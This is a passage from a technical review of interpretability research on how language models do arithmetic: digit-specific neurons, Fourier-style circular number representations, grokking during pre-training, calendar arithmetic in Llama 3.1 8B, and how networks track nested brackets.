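A model that changes one digit and keeps the other two must have at least partly separate routes for them, but the separation is incomplete. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points. The predicted answer, in which only the units digit changes, gained 31 of these points, and an answer with both the units and the tens from the source gained 11. About 30 points went to numbers that did not match any combination of digits from the two answers. These results also come from the best of seven thresholds for each group.

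The groups are far larger than the set of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues kept. In Llama 3 8B's addition, an average of 60.3 per cent of a layer's MLP neurons belonged to one of the digit groups. Copying so many activations shows where the information about a digit is, but reveals little about how the neurons calculate it. The main experiments also used only problems without carries, in which each digit of the answer is independent of the others, although Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms.

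Baeumel and colleagues conclude that language models do more than apply heuristics, because their computation is compositional. But a rule such as "the answer's tens digit is 6" could belong both to the group of neurons that handles the tens digit and to a bag of heuristics. Baeumel and colleagues also found that addition and subtraction use largely different neurons, sharing only 9 to 20 per cent of the top 100 for each digit position. Nikankin and colleagues found more overlap, with over half of the important neurons for each operation also serving another operation.

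### A neuron that fires for every tenth number

Neuron 8,969 in Llama 3 8B's first MLP responds to numbers that end in 8. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a digit pattern. In the rotation account, the neuron could be reading the circle of period 10.

For whole numbers, the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is a sum of a constant and waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. With m = n − 8 and c_T = cos(2πm/T), the expression

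(1 + 2c₁₀ + 2c₅ + 2c₃⅓ + 2c₂.₅ + c₂) / 10

equals 1 when n ends in 8 and 0 otherwise. Most of these periods are the ones that researchers have found in language models.

A neuron can also produce the pattern from a single wave, for example if its input is cos(2πm/10) − 0.85 and it passes on only positive values.

| Last digit of n | 8 | 7 or 9 | 6 or 0 | 5 or 1 | 4 or 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
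| Wave | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 |
| Input | 0.15 | −0.04 | −0.54 | −1.16 | −1.66 | −1.85 |
| Activation | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron's input is a smooth wave, but its activation looks like a rule about the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the inputs of GPT-J's neurons, before the activation function, while Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by their activations, so their descriptions of the same neuron could differ and both be correct.

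The descriptions differ for neurons without a suitable period. Another neuron in Llama's first MLP responds to numbers near 17 and near 170, which share digits but little else. The neuron for multiples of 8 doesn't fit the helix well either. The helix's circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so they depend only on a number's last two digits, which do not determine whether it is a multiple of 8. Claude 3.5 Haiku has units for sums that begin with 9 or 95, and these sums do not occur at regular intervals. Such cases support Nikankin and colleagues' reply to the Fourier account of Zhou and colleagues, that periodic features are only part of a wider mechanism.

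Kantamneni and Tegmark can reply that their formula, which combines a straight line with waves of only four periods, kept about 75 per cent of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons. Much of that model's arithmetic therefore depends on neurons tuned to waves. But the formula is less simple than it looks, because it has 27 constants for each neuron, or about 124,000 across the 4,587 neurons they fitted. In the toy network, a formula with a single frequency described most of the neurons, and replacing those neurons with the formula did not reduce accuracy.

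The removal tests do not settle whether the models use heuristics or an algorithm. If they use heuristics, removing the neurons for answers ending in 8 should mainly harm sums with such answers. But a rotation method made of neurons tuned to different parts of a circle would probably suffer the same damage, because each neuron would contribute most to answers at its own part of the circle. The models' errors are also weak evidence. Nikankin and colleagues contrast these errors with the robustness of a genuine algorithm, but the Pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues also made errors when they had too few circles.

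Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems. Both studies examined GPT-J. One used bare prompts with numbers up to 300, and the model got 23 per cent of additions right. In the other, Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt because this made the model much more accurate, and it got 80.5 per cent right. They found that GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones. A model could use a fairly regular method for two-digit sums and a looser collection of rules for larger ones.

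The stronger version of the rotation account would need a rule that predicts which patterns the neurons cover, how strongly each neuron contributes, and why their total favours the right answer for every pair of numbers. Researchers have such a rule for the toy networks. For language models, Kantamneni and Tegmark fit each neuron separately and acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods the models use. "Heuristics" is therefore currently the safer description of how language models combine their neurons, even if many of the heuristics use circular representations of numbers.

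### Gradual learning or a late jump?

The toy network first memorised its training pairs, then replaced memorisation with a general method. A pre-trained model's training history might show whether it made a similar change. Nikankin and colleagues looked for one in Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They examined a copy every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the first that was good at arithmetic, to the last at step 143,000.

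The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually during training. At each earlier point, neurons from that final set provided an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution. Other heuristics appeared for a while, then lost importance. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a separate mechanism that could answer without them.

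Pythia's heuristics and the toy network's rotation method both developed gradually, so this alone doesn't distinguish Pythia from grokking. The rotation method formed over thousands of epochs, and only the toy network's accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The clearer difference is that Pythia's heuristics didn't replace an earlier mechanism, though this is known only from step 23,000 onwards, and any replacement before then would have been missed. Pythia is also a weak example of successful learning, since it finished with 30 per cent accuracy on addition and 4 per cent on subtraction.

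Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in pre-training more broadly. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining*, they examined ten copies of OLMoE saved at different points in its training. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's error on it was low and stayed close to its final value. They then matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

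The model's performance on the questions improved after its error on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts it learned later. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because it happened at different times for different groups. The model had to memorise many more texts in mathematics and programming than in the other two areas before its performance improved.

They also tracked each text's route through OLMoE's subnetworks. After the error levelled off, the routes for different texts became more alike, and the choices of subnetwork in successive layers became more consistent. They interpret this as the model finding structure it can share between texts.

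The evidence for a delay is less direct than in the toy network. Li and colleagues had to fine-tune each copy of the model to follow instructions before testing it, and they focused on questions that the model answered consistently by the end. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of the change comes from pre-training. They also object to defining grokking by training error, without a separate set of unseen examples.

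Their own experiment restores that separation, but for grammar. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. In each pair, a critical phrase contains the difference between the sentences and the words needed to judge it. They split the pairs by whether either version of this phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For all five grammatical rules in the main analysis, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy first on the pairs whose phrase had appeared.

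Muckatira and colleagues compared the delays with those from 1,000 random divisions of the same pairs. They kept only rules whose delay was significant in at least two of three training runs, which excluded one of six candidates. But a random division does not control for how common the words are. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more frequent words, which could make them easier even if the model has not memorised the phrases.

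Neither of these studies examined plain sums. Sums are well suited to being divided by exposure, since researchers could compare those that appear in the training text with equally large ones that do not. If the model learned the unseen sums long after the seen ones, that would resemble grokking. A small, steadily closing gap in accuracy would instead fit the gradual growth that Nikankin and colleagues found in Pythia.

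## Do models use modular addition for months and weekdays?

"What month is six months after August?" is a modular addition problem in words. August is month 8, 8 + 6 is 14, and the remainder after dividing by 12 is 2, which is February. Because months and weekdays repeat in a cycle, a pre-trained model could answer such questions by rotating a point around a circle with 12 or 7 positions, as the toy network does with 113. These questions are the most direct test so far of whether language models use the toy network's algorithm.

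### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles with an automatic search. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. No single direction can describe a circle, which is two-dimensional, so they grouped dictionary directions that point similar ways and looked at the vectors each group could rebuild. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months, but among about 2,000 groups they inspected by eye, no others stood out as clearly.

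The models then completed prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions right, and Mistral got 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 10 and 8 right, about what guessing would give, so the circles alone are not enough to solve the task.

To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circles, Engels and colleagues took the vector at the position of the starting day or month, moved its point on the circle to that of a different day or month, and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole vector. They also found a circle for the answer at the last position in Mistral, but it became visible only after they subtracted everything that the starting day and the interval could each explain separately. They suggested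 that the models may compute the answer with something like the Clock or the Pizza.

The interventions do not show that models use modular addition. Moving August to September's place on the circle should change the answer whatever the model does with the month afterwards. A model that converted August to the number 8 and then did ordinary addition would respond in the same way.

### Counting past December

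Feucht and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock. When the interval was at most one full cycle, Llama got 82 per cent of the month questions right, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions. With intervals of up to two cycles, accuracy fell to between 65 and 71 per cent.

The table splits the questions with intervals of up to two cycles by whether the two numbers add up to more than one cycle, counting January and Monday as 1.

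| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Sum beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

Llama is much less accurate when the answer goes past December. If it were rotating around a circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January, because a circle has no start or end. Some of the gap comes from the longer intervals in the second column, but the published figures imply an accuracy of only about 67 per cent past December even when the interval is at most twelve months.

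Llama can't apply whatever method it uses for months to the same problem in mathematical notation. When Feucht and colleagues asked it questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", its accuracy was low for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. It did worse on these than on the calendar questions even when the sums were equally small. Engels and colleagues had likewise found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral could not solve prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

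### The step in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues first patched whole vectors to find where Llama combines the month and the interval. In "six months after August", the number six reaches the last position at around layer 15, and the month seems to follow through attention in layer 18.

They then used distributed alignment search to find separate directions for the starting month, the interval and the answer. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make Llama answer December, which is two months after October. They trained the search separately for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, using only prompts that Llama answered correctly.

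For the three calendar and clock tasks, patches made just before layer 18's MLP gave the predicted answer for 93 to 99 per cent of new prompt pairs. Just after that MLP, patching the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while patching the answer succeeded 85 to 98 per cent of the time. In plain sums, the two numbers were harder to separate, and patching them succeeded 62 and 64 per cent of the time, but patching the sum just after the same MLP succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

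If Llama rotated a point around the circle of months, the circle should be present at the last position in layer 18. Probes found the circle at the position of the word "August" in successive layers. At the last position, however, they did not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer itself could be patched.

The probes searched only the five directions in which the vectors vary most, which weakens this evidence against rotation. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues could see the answer's circle in the main directions only after removing the effects of the starting day and the interval. The probes could have missed a circle in layer 18 for the same reason.

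### Fourteen or February?

Patching within a single task can't show whether layer 18 produces 14 or February, because both lead to the same final answer. Feucht and colleagues therefore patched between tasks.

They first copied the part of the vector that carries the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. If Llama represents the answer as a number at this stage, it should now answer February, the 14th month counting from January. Copying sums this way at layer 18 produced the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40 per cent of the time. For months, the success rate was about as high as Llama's normal accuracy on questions with similar sums.

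Feucht and colleagues also patched in the other direction. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, Llama answered 14. Questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have March as their answer, but after patching, Llama answered 3 for one and 15 for the other. This is the strongest evidence against addition modulo 12 at this step, because a total already reduced modulo 12 would be 3 in both cases. The patch produced the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. They suggest that Llama may not represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions, where the sums are always small. Llama never answered a patched addition prompt with the name of a month.

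The same method helps explain Llama's mistakes. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 12. Llama gets this question wrong, but patching its internal result into an addition prompt gives 30. Across the month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, 63 per cent of these interventions produced the correct sum. So in many cases Llama adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum into a month, which is consistent with the drop in accuracy past December.

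The results for weekdays are less clear, perhaps because people disagree about which day comes first. If Monday is 1, the sum for five days after Monday should be 6, but patching the result into an addition prompt gives 10. The other weekday questions are also off by 4. In a separate experiment, Feucht and colleagues got the most consistent results when they counted Saturday as 0. They acknowledge that they do not understand how Llama numbers the weekdays, but the two numberings are compatible. Saturday is 10 in the first and 0 in the second, and the second experiment changed only the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, on which 0 and 10 have the same position.

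Feucht and colleagues tested whether the circles found in plain sums also matter for calendar questions. They trained their probes on sums alone, then used them to move the result of a calendar question to a new number on several circles at once. For "four months after March", moving the result from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the intervention shifted the output to the intended month, weekday or hour, but it worked for most targets with "seven months after January" and largely failed with "three months after January". As with plain sums, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size.

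### The 28 shared neurons

To find the neurons that do the addition, Feucht and colleagues took the fixed direction d that each neuron in layer 18's MLP writes and measured how much of it lies within the directions R that the search had found for the result:

ω(d) = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖.

A score of 1 means that the neuron's output lies entirely within those directions, and 0 means that none of it does. Most neurons scored low. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, which selected 28 neurons for plain addition, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that MLP. The same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except for one hours neuron.

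The neurons fall into six groups, whose activations repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Each group writes to the circle with the same period. The two neurons with the strongest period-100 pattern matter only for plain addition, which makes sense because the calendar questions never produce such large sums.

The table shows Llama's accuracy when Feucht and colleagues zeroed either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in that MLP. The intervals for the first three tasks are at most one cycle long.

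| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons set to zero | All others set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks, but Llama still performs well above chance without them, so other parts of the network must contribute. Keeping only the 28 neurons mainly reduced accuracy on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold may have excluded other neurons with long periods.

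They also tested other wordings, and accuracy fell on all of them without the 28 neurons. But even with those neurons, Llama was poor at some of these questions. It was right only 19 per cent of the time when asked which month a pregnant woman would give birth in. The results therefore describe a mechanism that Llama often fails to use successfully outside the standard wording.

### How one neuron combines two inputs

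Because Llama's MLPs are gated, each neuron multiplies two readings of the vector h:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h).

Here g and u are the neuron's gate and up weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If g reads the starting hour and u reads the interval, the neuron can respond to a particular combination of hour and interval.

Neuron 8,887 works like this in the hours task. Its gate weights respond when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up weights respond when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. "Six hours after 15:00" and "eleven hours after 10:00" both meet these conditions. The answer to both is 21:00, and 21 also leaves a remainder of 1. Feucht and colleagues call this a split pattern and found it in 17 of the 28 neurons for hours. The other 11 have mixed patterns, in which both sets of weights respond to both inputs. In plain addition,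 all 28 are mixed, which may be related to why the two numbers are hard to patch separately in that task.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplication step in GPT-J. A split neuron could in principle perform it. If the gate followed a wave in the starting hour and the up weights followed one in the interval, their product would contain the wave for the sum of the hour and the interval. Other neurons with the same period could cancel the unwanted terms, as in the toy networks that He and colleagues analysed. This simplified account ignores SiLU, and Feucht and colleagues did not fit such waves to the neurons. They suggest only that the split helps the model combine information from two sources.

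They do show that neurons with the same period work together. For "four hours after 18:00", they scaled the direction each neuron writes by the neuron's activation and added up the results on each circle. The total pointed towards the position of 22 on the circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. So the neurons have more structure than a loose collection of rules, although neuron 8,887 alone would fit Nikankin and colleagues' description of a heuristic quite well.

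Of the two neurons with period 2, one responds when an even number and an odd number are added, and the other when both are even. They push the output in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero, some of the probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. The larger circles still narrowed the answer down, but without the period-2 circle Llama was less able to tell adjacent months apart.

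Llama therefore computes something like modular sums, but with periods suited to decimal numbers. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 on several circles in parallel. Together, the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 give only the last digit, 4, so Llama also needs a longer period, such as 20, to tell 14 from 4 or 24. It uses the same neurons for "6 + 8 =", which involves no cycle. Goodfire suggests that training favours this reuse because a model has limited parameters for everything it learns.

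### What the circle of weekdays represents

Llama still has circles for months and weekdays, even if it adds in another way. Goodfire reported that weekdays form a circle in both Llama's representations and its output behaviour. Engels and colleagues found evidence that the weekday circle might represent continuous time. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" was slightly closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" was, and "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday.

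Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the positions between two days represent anything, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The time of day shifted the weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved Llama's representation of Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed Llama's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift in a direction that separates early from late times, but lies outside the circle, changed it by between one and two hours. Llama represents the time of day largely separately from the weekday circle.

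Gupta and colleagues also moved the vector steadily around the circle in layer 2. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly between them, as if the circle had seven separate states. In layer 28, near the output, the same movement changed the output more smoothly, which may explain why earlier work reported gradual changes. They caution that low sensitivity to small changes may not always indicate a separate state, and weekdays have only seven values to begin with.

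This finding does not rule out rotation, because seven separate positions would be enough for a model to rotate by whole days. But it makes the circle weaker evidence of how the model computes. Gupta and colleagues note that correlations in training text can produce circular arrangements, so the circle could exist even if the model doesn't use it for addition.

### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February, the step where it has to account for the cycle of twelve and where it often seems to fail. Llama could use a lookup table, with 2 and 14 as separate entries for February, or it could subtract 12. A lookup table would fit the low accuracy for large sums, which are probably rarer in text, but no experiment has tested this.

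Their account also covers only addition in one model. They did not examine questions that count backwards, such as "what month is four months before July?", or questions about how far apart two months are.

There is some evidence of a similar division between earlier and later layers in other models. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on month questions. The models answered 95, 85 and 70 per cent correctly, respectively, when the researchers compared only the scores of the twelve months. The researchers shifted the models' vectors to change either the starting month at its own position or the predicted month at the last position. Changing the starting month worked mainly in about the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the predicted month worked mainly in the last third,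 with a sharp switch between them. Weekday and clock questions gave the same pattern.

In Llama, this switch happens at about the depth where the circle for the answer appears. The circle may appear after the addition because Haim and McNamee grouped prompts by predicted month, which puts sums of 3 and 15 in the same group. Averaging over that group would blur the result while the model still represents it as a number. But they did not patch between calendar questions and plain sums, so it is unknown whether Mistral and Qwen also add in base ten before naming a month.

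## Do models represent the nested structure of an expression?

Most of the sums in the earlier sections have two numbers and one operation. In an expression such as (5 − (2 − 3)), the brackets also matter, and a network that ignored them would output 0 instead of 6. It has to track the structure somehow, perhaps by solving the inner bracket first and storing the result. The most direct evidence on this comes from small networks trained on bracketed expressions. There is less evidence for pre-trained models, and most of it concerns other kinds of problem.

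### Two ways to work through brackets

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained networks on fully bracketed sums and differences of whole numbers from −10 to 10. They described two methods for solving these expressions from left to right.

The **recursive strategy** solves inner brackets first. When a bracket opens, it puts the result so far and the pending sign on a stack (a store where the last item added is the first removed) and starts again from 0. When the bracket closes, it removes them from the stack and combines them with the bracket's result.

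The **cumulative strategy** keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it appears. It has to track whether earlier minus signs have flipped the current one. In (5 − (2 − 3)), the first minus flips the second, so the 3 is added. The table shows both strategies on this expression, leaving out the 0 that the outermost bracket puts on the stack, which has no effect.

| Symbol | Recursive: current result | Recursive: on the stack | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: sign for the next number |
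|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | Empty | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | Empty | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | Empty | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 and − | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 5 and − | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 5 and − | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 5 and − | 6 | + |
| ) | 6 | Empty | 6 | − |
| ) | 6 | Empty | 6 | + |

Both strategies give 6, but after the 3 the recursive one holds −1 and the cumulative one already holds 6. The cumulative strategy needs a stack of signs but not a stack of results. The 2 is added in (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)) and subtracted in (8 + ((5 − 7) − 2)), so the first sign still matters after the innermost bracket closes.

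### What the recurrent networks held

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs). Both kinds of network read one symbol at a time and update a single vector, the hidden state, which here had only 15 entries. GRUs also learn how much of the old state to keep at each step. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the test expressions contained up to nine. Most GRUs handled the new lengths, and their errors grew slowly as the expressions got longer. Three of the simple networks failed even with three numbers, and it was unclear whether the other 17 actually used the brackets.

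To find out which strategy the best GRU followed, the researchers used diagnostic classifiers, which are linear probes that use the hidden state after each symbol to predict the sequence of values a strategy would produce. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals of the cumulative strategy, but at only 0.52 with the results of the recursive one. Another probe predicted the current sign with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy in expressions of up to five numbers, and 93 per cent with nine.

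The two strategies produce exactly the same values for an expression like (((5 − 2) − 3) − 4), where all the brackets open at the start. A model that follows one strategy will therefore show some correlation with the other, so the 0.52 does not mean that the GRU partly follows the recursive strategy.

The evidence also fits the cumulative strategy imperfectly. The probes did very well on expressions like the one above and poorly on ones like (5 − (2 − (3 − 4))), where all the brackets close at the end. Hupkes and colleagues found this puzzling, because in the second kind no numbers are left to add by the time the brackets close, so the stored signs are never used. They left the question open. This may be because each number's sign in the first kind is the operator just before it, whereas in the second it depends on every minus so far. A network that relied mainly on the nearest operator would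 do well on the first kind and badly on the second. The GRU must do more than that, given how well the probe read the sign in short expressions.

Given the 0.95, the model probably does not keep a stack of separate results. But the researchers did not intervene on the hidden state, for example by raising the running total by 2 halfway through an expression and checking whether the final answer also rose by 2.

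The third type of network, a TreeRNN, had no choice of strategy. It receives the bracket structure from outside, combines a number, an operator and a number into one vector, and then uses that vector as an input to the next combination. The question was only how it combines them. Hupkes and colleagues gave it vectors with two entries, so they could plot every step:

1. The weights move the left and right numbers onto nearly perpendicular lines, and move plus and minus in roughly opposite directions.
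2. The network adds the three resulting vectors and a constant.
3. A function called tanh squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1.

The vectors for evaluated brackets and single numbers lie in different parts of the plane, but the weights move both onto the same two lines, so the network can repeat the same step at every level of nesting. Six of the eight TreeRNNs judged which of two expressions was larger, or whether they were equal, with 98 to 99 per cent accuracy, while the other two did no better than guessing. So a network can learn a recursive solution, at least when its designers build recursion into it.

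### Comparing a network with a whole tree

A linear probe can predict a single number, such as a running total, but it can't easily predict a whole tree of brackets. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, compared similarities instead. For each pair of expressions, they measured how similar the network's two vectors were and how many fragments the two syntax trees had in common. If the network organises expressions by their structure, the two measures should correlate. In a second version, they compared every expression with 200 reference expressions and used regression to predict the tree similarities from the vector similarities.

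Their recurrent networks were LSTMs, and the expressions used addition and subtraction modulo 10. For example, ((6 + 2) − (3 + 7)) becomes 8 − 0 = 8. They trained one network to give the expression's value, one to give the depth of its tree, and one to rewrite it with each operator in front of its operands. All the scores in the table are correlations.

| Network | Depth of the tree, linear probe | Tree similarity, regression | Tree similarity, direct |
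|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.33 |
| Trained to give the value | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Trained to give the depth | 1.00 | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Trained to rewrite the expression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

A linear probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. In the first row, the network has random weights, yet a probe predicts the depth of the tree from it with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation of 0.70 for the network that calculates values is therefore not evidence that it learned to represent nesting.

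The network trained to calculate does better on the direct comparison. Its score rose by 0.34 from the untrained network's, compared with a rise of 0.86 for the rewriting network. Chrupała and Alishahi argue that, for this measure, the change from the untrained network is the best estimate of what training contributed. They warn against subtracting the regression scores in the same way, because the same information can be readable from a trained and an untrained network for different reasons. Overall, learning to calculate seems to have made the tree explicit to a much smaller degree than learning to rewrite did. This would fit a cumulative strategy, which needs only a total and some signs, but they did not test for one.

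They also applied the method to BERT, a transformer pre-trained on general text, using English sentences instead of arithmetic. The direct correlation with the sentences' grammatical trees was 0.32 in BERT's best layer and 0.14 in the best layer of an untrained copy.

### Transformers trained on nested structures

A transformer can attend to all the earlier symbols at once, so it doesn't have to store what it has computed so far in one hidden state. But it has a fixed number of layers to process the levels of nesting.

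In *Physics of Language Models: Part 1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on strings from invented grammars. In these grammars, each symbol expands into two or three others, and after six rounds the string can be 729 symbols long. The strings have no brackets, so the boundaries between units are hard to find. Linear probes on the last layer could recover which larger units each symbol belonged to. For the hardest grammar, their accuracy was between 86 and 100 per cent across five levels of nesting, compared with 45 to 71 per cent for an untrained transformer.

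They also found that symbols at the end of one unit attend strongly to the ends of neighbouring units. They take this as evidence of something like dynamic programming, which solves a long stretch by joining solutions for shorter ones. But they also tested a variant with fixed, uniform attention, which could not single out the ends of units. It learned the hardest grammars better than the standard version, and the probes recovered the tree from it at least as well. Strong attention between the ends of units therefore can't be essential for representing the tree.

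*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) comes closer to describing an algorithm. To find its next step, the transformer uses attention heads that move information up a tree, one level per layer. If other transformers work this way, the number of layers limits how many levels they can handle before they have to output intermediate results.

### Knowing which quantities matter

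In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied nesting in word problems, where one quantity depends on others that themselves depend on others. They trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on problems generated by a program, so it had seen no ordinary text. The problems concern things like the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. All arithmetic is modulo 23, to keep the numbers small, and the model writes out its solution step by step.

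A problem might define X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, with a question about Y. The shortest solution computes X and then Y, and leaves out E. The training solutions contained only necessary steps, and the model learned to write solutions the same way. It solved 99 per cent of new problems of the kind it had trained on, almost always without an unnecessary step. It also did well on many longer problems. Ye and colleagues trained one version on solutions of up to 15 operations and tested it on problems that needed up to 23.

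To leave out E, the model has to distinguish it from X before it writes anything about either. To test for this, the researchers cut off the text after the question, added the name of a quantity, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer to predict whether that quantity was necessary. They froze the model's weights except for a small trainable change to the input embeddings. The classifier was right 99.8 per cent of the time for problems with 15 operations and 94.7 per cent for those with 23. Other probes predicted a quantity's value, whether the model had already computed it, whether the model could compute it next, and whether one quantity depended on another. The dependency probe was about 98 per cent accurate or better, even for quantities the question did not require.

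As a control, Ye and colleagues ran the same procedure on a transformer with random weights and got much lower scores. The high scores therefore come from what the model learned, not from the training of the probe. They conclude that by the end of the question the model already encodes the full list of necessary quantities. This goes somewhat further than the probe results support, because the frozen model processes the added name with all of its layers and can attend to the whole problem as it does so. It might compute whether E is necessary only when the name E appears.

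The link between the probe's readings and the model's mistakes is stronger evidence that the probed information matters. On problems where the researchers had swapped in a new question, the model sometimes wrote a correct solution that included an unnecessary quantity. The probe, applied before the solution began, labelled only about 17 to 49 per cent of these quantities as unnecessary, although it was right for 90 to 98 per cent of all quantities on the same kind of problem. This is still a correlation, since Ye and colleagues did not change the representation of E to see whether the model would then include it.

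They also found that depth matters more than size. A transformer with 16 layers and vectors of 576 entries solved harder problems than one with 4 layers and vectors of 1,920 entries, although the shallower model was twice as large. One would expect this if each layer can work through only a limited number of dependencies.

### Reasoning trees in GPT-2 and LLaMA

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for trees in models that had been through pre-training on general text. They tried to recover the steps of a solution from the attention weights at the last position, averaged over heads. For each task they asked whether these weights reveal which parts of the input are useful, and then in what order the useful parts belong in the tree. They used a simple classifier that compares each case with its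 nearest neighbours, and corrected its score with an untrained model:

score = (F − F_untrained) / (1 − F_untrained),

where F is a standard measure of classification quality. A score of 0 means that the attention reveals no more than in an untrained model, and 1 means perfect recovery.

Hou and colleagues gave GPT-2 the task of finding the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. For k = 3, the useful numbers are the three smallest, and the answer is the largest of those. Pre-trained GPT-2 couldn't do this at all, so they fine-tuned a separate copy for each k from 1 to 8, which raised accuracy to 91–99.6 per cent. Fine-tuning also raised the score for picking out the useful numbers from 0.06–0.26 to 0.77–0.94, and the score for placing the answer above the others from at most 0.21 to at least 0.88. The useful numbers could be identified from the early layers, but the answer could not be singled out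 reliably until layer 10 of 12.

They then removed attention heads from the fine-tuned GPT-2. Some heads attend to numbers of a particular rank, and others to particular positions in the list. Removing the 10 per cent of heads most focused on rank greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40 per cent most focused on position did little harm. The model therefore depends on heads that respond to size. But any method of finding the third smallest number would depend on them, so this result is weaker evidence for the two-stage process inferred from the probe.

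LLaMA 7B, without fine-tuning, answered two kinds of plain-language question with four solved examples in the prompt. The first kind was whether a claim followed from a list of facts and rules. As the list grew from 4 statements to 24, accuracy fell from 95 to 86 per cent, the score for picking out the useful statements fell from 0.45 to 0.09, and the score for ordering them fell from 0.93 to 0.80. The second kind was school science questions. The useful statements were almost perfectly recoverable (0.97), but LLaMA answered only 56 per cent of the questions correctly, so attention to the right statements is evidently not enough.

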